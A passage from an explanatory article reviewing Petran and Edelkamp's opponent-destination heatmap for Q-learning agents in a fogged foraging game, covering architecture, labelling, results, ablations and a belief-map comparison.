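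1. Each observation is a stack of grids showing features such as walls, food and agents. The model subtracts the previous observation from the current one and adds the differences as extra grids. If the opponent moves one square in full view, its old square gets −1 and its new square +1. A −1 on its own can mean that the opponent has just disappeared into the fog.
2. A small convolutional network compresses each observation, with its differences, into a vector.
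3. A transformer processes the current vector together with those from up to 50 earlier steps.
4. The final layer gives each of the 121 squares a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a heatmap of likely destinations.

The correct answers are known only after the episode, when the algorithm works backwards through the record and labels each step with the location of the next food the opponent reached. For example, if the opponent ate at steps 12 and 20 and never again, steps 1 to 12 get the location of the first item and steps 13 to 20 get the location of the second. The remaining steps get the opponent's final position. These labels record where the opponent ended up, which may not be where it was trying to go. If it set off for one item and turned away because the ego agent was closer, the label shows only the item it reached later.

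The model also gets partial credit for predicting a square near the correct one. Before training, the algorithm spreads each label over the surrounding squares, giving a square at distance d from the correct one a weight of exp(−d²/2σ²). The variance σ² falls from 2 to 0.5 during training, so an adjacent square's weight falls from 78% to 37% of the correct square's.

The Q-network receives the heatmap Ĝ as an extra grid aligned with the observation and learns Q(o, a, Ĝ). This lets it compare the opponent's likely destination directly with the positions of walls and food. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial Intention Maps for Multi-Agent Mobile Manipulation*, found that this format can make a large difference. Teams of four robots had to carry 20 objects through narrow doorways. Without information about each other's plans, they delivered 14.0 objects on average. Receiving the others'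 destinations as coordinates raised this only to 14.1, while receiving their planned paths drawn on a map raised it to 19.6. A path contains more information than a destination, but marking just the destinations on the map also generally worked better than giving coordinates.

### Results on two foraging maps

Petran and Edelkamp used a dense map with five food items near the centre and a sparse map with seven items spread behind walls. The agents could see either two squares (thick fog) or five (thin fog). Both maps are symmetric, so two equally good players should each collect half of the food. This game value is 2.5 items on the dense map and 3.5 on the sparse one. The baseline was the same Q-network without the heatmap, and the researchers trained each configuration with three random seeds.

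The experiments tested a three-step target as well as the usual one-step Q-learning target. The three-step target uses the next three rewards before relying on an estimate, so a reward affects the estimated values of earlier decisions sooner. With one-step targets on the sparse map, one baseline run collapsed in thick fog, and all three runs in thin fog finished at only 37–46% of the game value. The agent with the opponent model never collapsed.

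With three-step targets, training was stable for both agents. On the sparse map, the agent with the model then recovered 95% of the game value in thick fog and 99.9% in thin fog against the opponent it had trained with, compared with 77% and 88% for the baseline. The table shows the model's advantage in food items per game and the standard deviation across seeds. The last column comes from a test in which the researchers blanked the heatmap.

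| Opponent | Fog | Advantage | Advantage with heatmap blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training opponent | Thick | +0.64 ± 0.20 | −0.47 |
| Training opponent | Thin | +0.41 ± 0.07 | −0.07 |
| New forager | Thick | +0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.37 |
| New forager | Thin | +0.52 ± 0.10 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | Thick | +0.12 ± 0.39 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | Thin | +0.02 ± 0.09 | −0.10 |

The training opponent goes to the nearest food it believes is there, unless it estimates that the ego agent is closer. The new forager picks a food item at random and keeps it as its target. The tracker sees the whole map. Of the food it can reach before the ego agent, it goes to the item nearest the ego agent. Petran and Edelkamp argue that predicting the tracker's intention adds little because the tracker follows the ego agent, which already observes its own position.

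The thick-fog result against the tracker is too noisy to support this argument, since the standard deviation is more than three times the advantage. The thin-fog result is better evidence, but worse predictions by the opponent model could also explain it. The model was pre-trained on games between foragers of both kinds, so the tracker was the only opponent whose behaviour it had never seen. Because pre-training included the new forager, the results against that forager show that the Q-network can cope with a new opponent, but not that the heatmap model can.

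On the dense map, both agents collected nearly all of their expected share whenever training was stable. Losing a race for one item matters less when another is close by, so predicting an opponent's intentions can help only a little.

### What blanking the heatmap reveals

The heatmap could help by making training steadier or by giving agents useful information during play. To separate these effects, Petran and Edelkamp set every heatmap value to zero in trained agents.

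On the sparse map in thick fog, with three-step targets, blanking the heatmap reduced the agent's score against its training opponent from 3.33 to 2.23 items and turned its 0.64 advantage over the baseline into a 0.47 deficit. The agent relied heavily on the heatmap during play in this setting. In thin fog the score fell by only 0.48, as expected if the heatmap matters less when the agent can see more.

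The outcome was different where the baseline had trained badly. With one-step targets in thin fog, the advantage against the training opponent fell from 1.50 to 0.84. In thick fog on the dense map, it fell only from 0.57 to 0.53. Most of the benefit there must have come from steadier training. Petran and Edelkamp did not establish how the heatmap steadies training. It may help to explain why the same move sometimes leads to food and sometimes doesn't, which would make the Q-learning targets less confusing.

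Blanking the heatmap probably exaggerates how much the agent gains from the information in it. The probabilities in a real heatmap always add up to 1, so the Q-network had never received a grid of zeros, and the unfamiliar input may have caused some of the drop. The deficit of 0.47 therefore doesn't mean that training with the model made the agent worse at everything else. Feeding in a heatmap from a different game would remove the useful information while keeping the input realistic.

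### When a belief map is enough

The results in the table come from agents without a belief map. Petran and Edelkamp also tested agents with one. The map holds estimated positions of the food and the opponent. It starts from the opening layout and changes whenever the agent sees something new, but it does not predict where the opponent is going.

On the sparse map in thin fog, adding the belief map to both agents reduced the opponent model's advantage from 0.96 items to 0.04, averaged over one-step and three-step training. Roughly three fifths of this reduction came from the simpler baseline agent, which improved by about 0.56 items, from 68% to 84% of the game value. The rest came from the agent with the opponent model, which did worse when it also had the belief map.

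In thick fog, the advantage fell only from 0.90 to 0.60. An agent that rarely sees its opponent has few sightings to record, so predicting the opponent's destination can still help. On the dense map, the baseline did worst in thick fog with one-step targets. The belief map raised its score there from 53% to 75% of the game value, while the agent with the opponent model reached 91%.

### The missing history

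The baseline does not receive the history of observations from which the opponent model computes its heatmap. An agent with the heatmap might do better because it can infer the opponent's destination, or just because it has a memory of earlier observations. Petran and Edelkamp acknowledge that their experiments do not separate these explanations. Blanking the heatmap doesn't separate them either, since it removes both the prediction and the memory. The belief map's success in thin fog suggests that memory accounts for part of the advantage.

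Wu and colleagues' robot experiments offer a model for a better comparison. Without communication, one team received a map of the other robots' recent movements, another received predictions of their planned paths, and a third received predictions made with the help of the movement map. The movement history alone and the predictions made without it each helped less than communicating the planned paths, but predictions that used the history worked almost as well as communication. This suggests that predicting intentions from a history can add something beyond the history itself, at least for cooperative robots that share the same training.

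The foraging experiments lack a baseline that processes the same 50 observations with a recurrent memory or a transformer but learns only from reward. Tacchetti and colleagues' experiments included a recurrent baseline, but everything in the games was visible, so the results cannot show how much an explicit prediction adds when fog hides part of the game.

### Is inferring a destination cheap?

During play, Petran and Edelkamp's model needs only the ego agent's own observations, and they ran their final tests on an ordinary laptop processor. Most of the work comes earlier, in pre-training the model and producing the labels based on hidden information (see the section on costs). Pre-training takes 20 passes over recorded games between rule-based players, and someone has to write those players first.

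The figure of roughly seven GPU-hours per run covers both the baseline and the agent with the opponent model, so the opponent model's share is unknown. There are 48 runs, totalling about 340 GPU-hours, across two maps, two vision ranges, two kinds of target, belief map on or off, and three seeds.

Destination prediction was also easy in this task. The food was in the same five or seven places in every game, so the model could learn a short list of likely destinations. If the food moved between games, the model would have to find the possible destinations before choosing between them, and in thick fog it might not have seen them yet. A belief map needs no labels or pre-training, so it is the better first choice when the ego agent can see much of the map.
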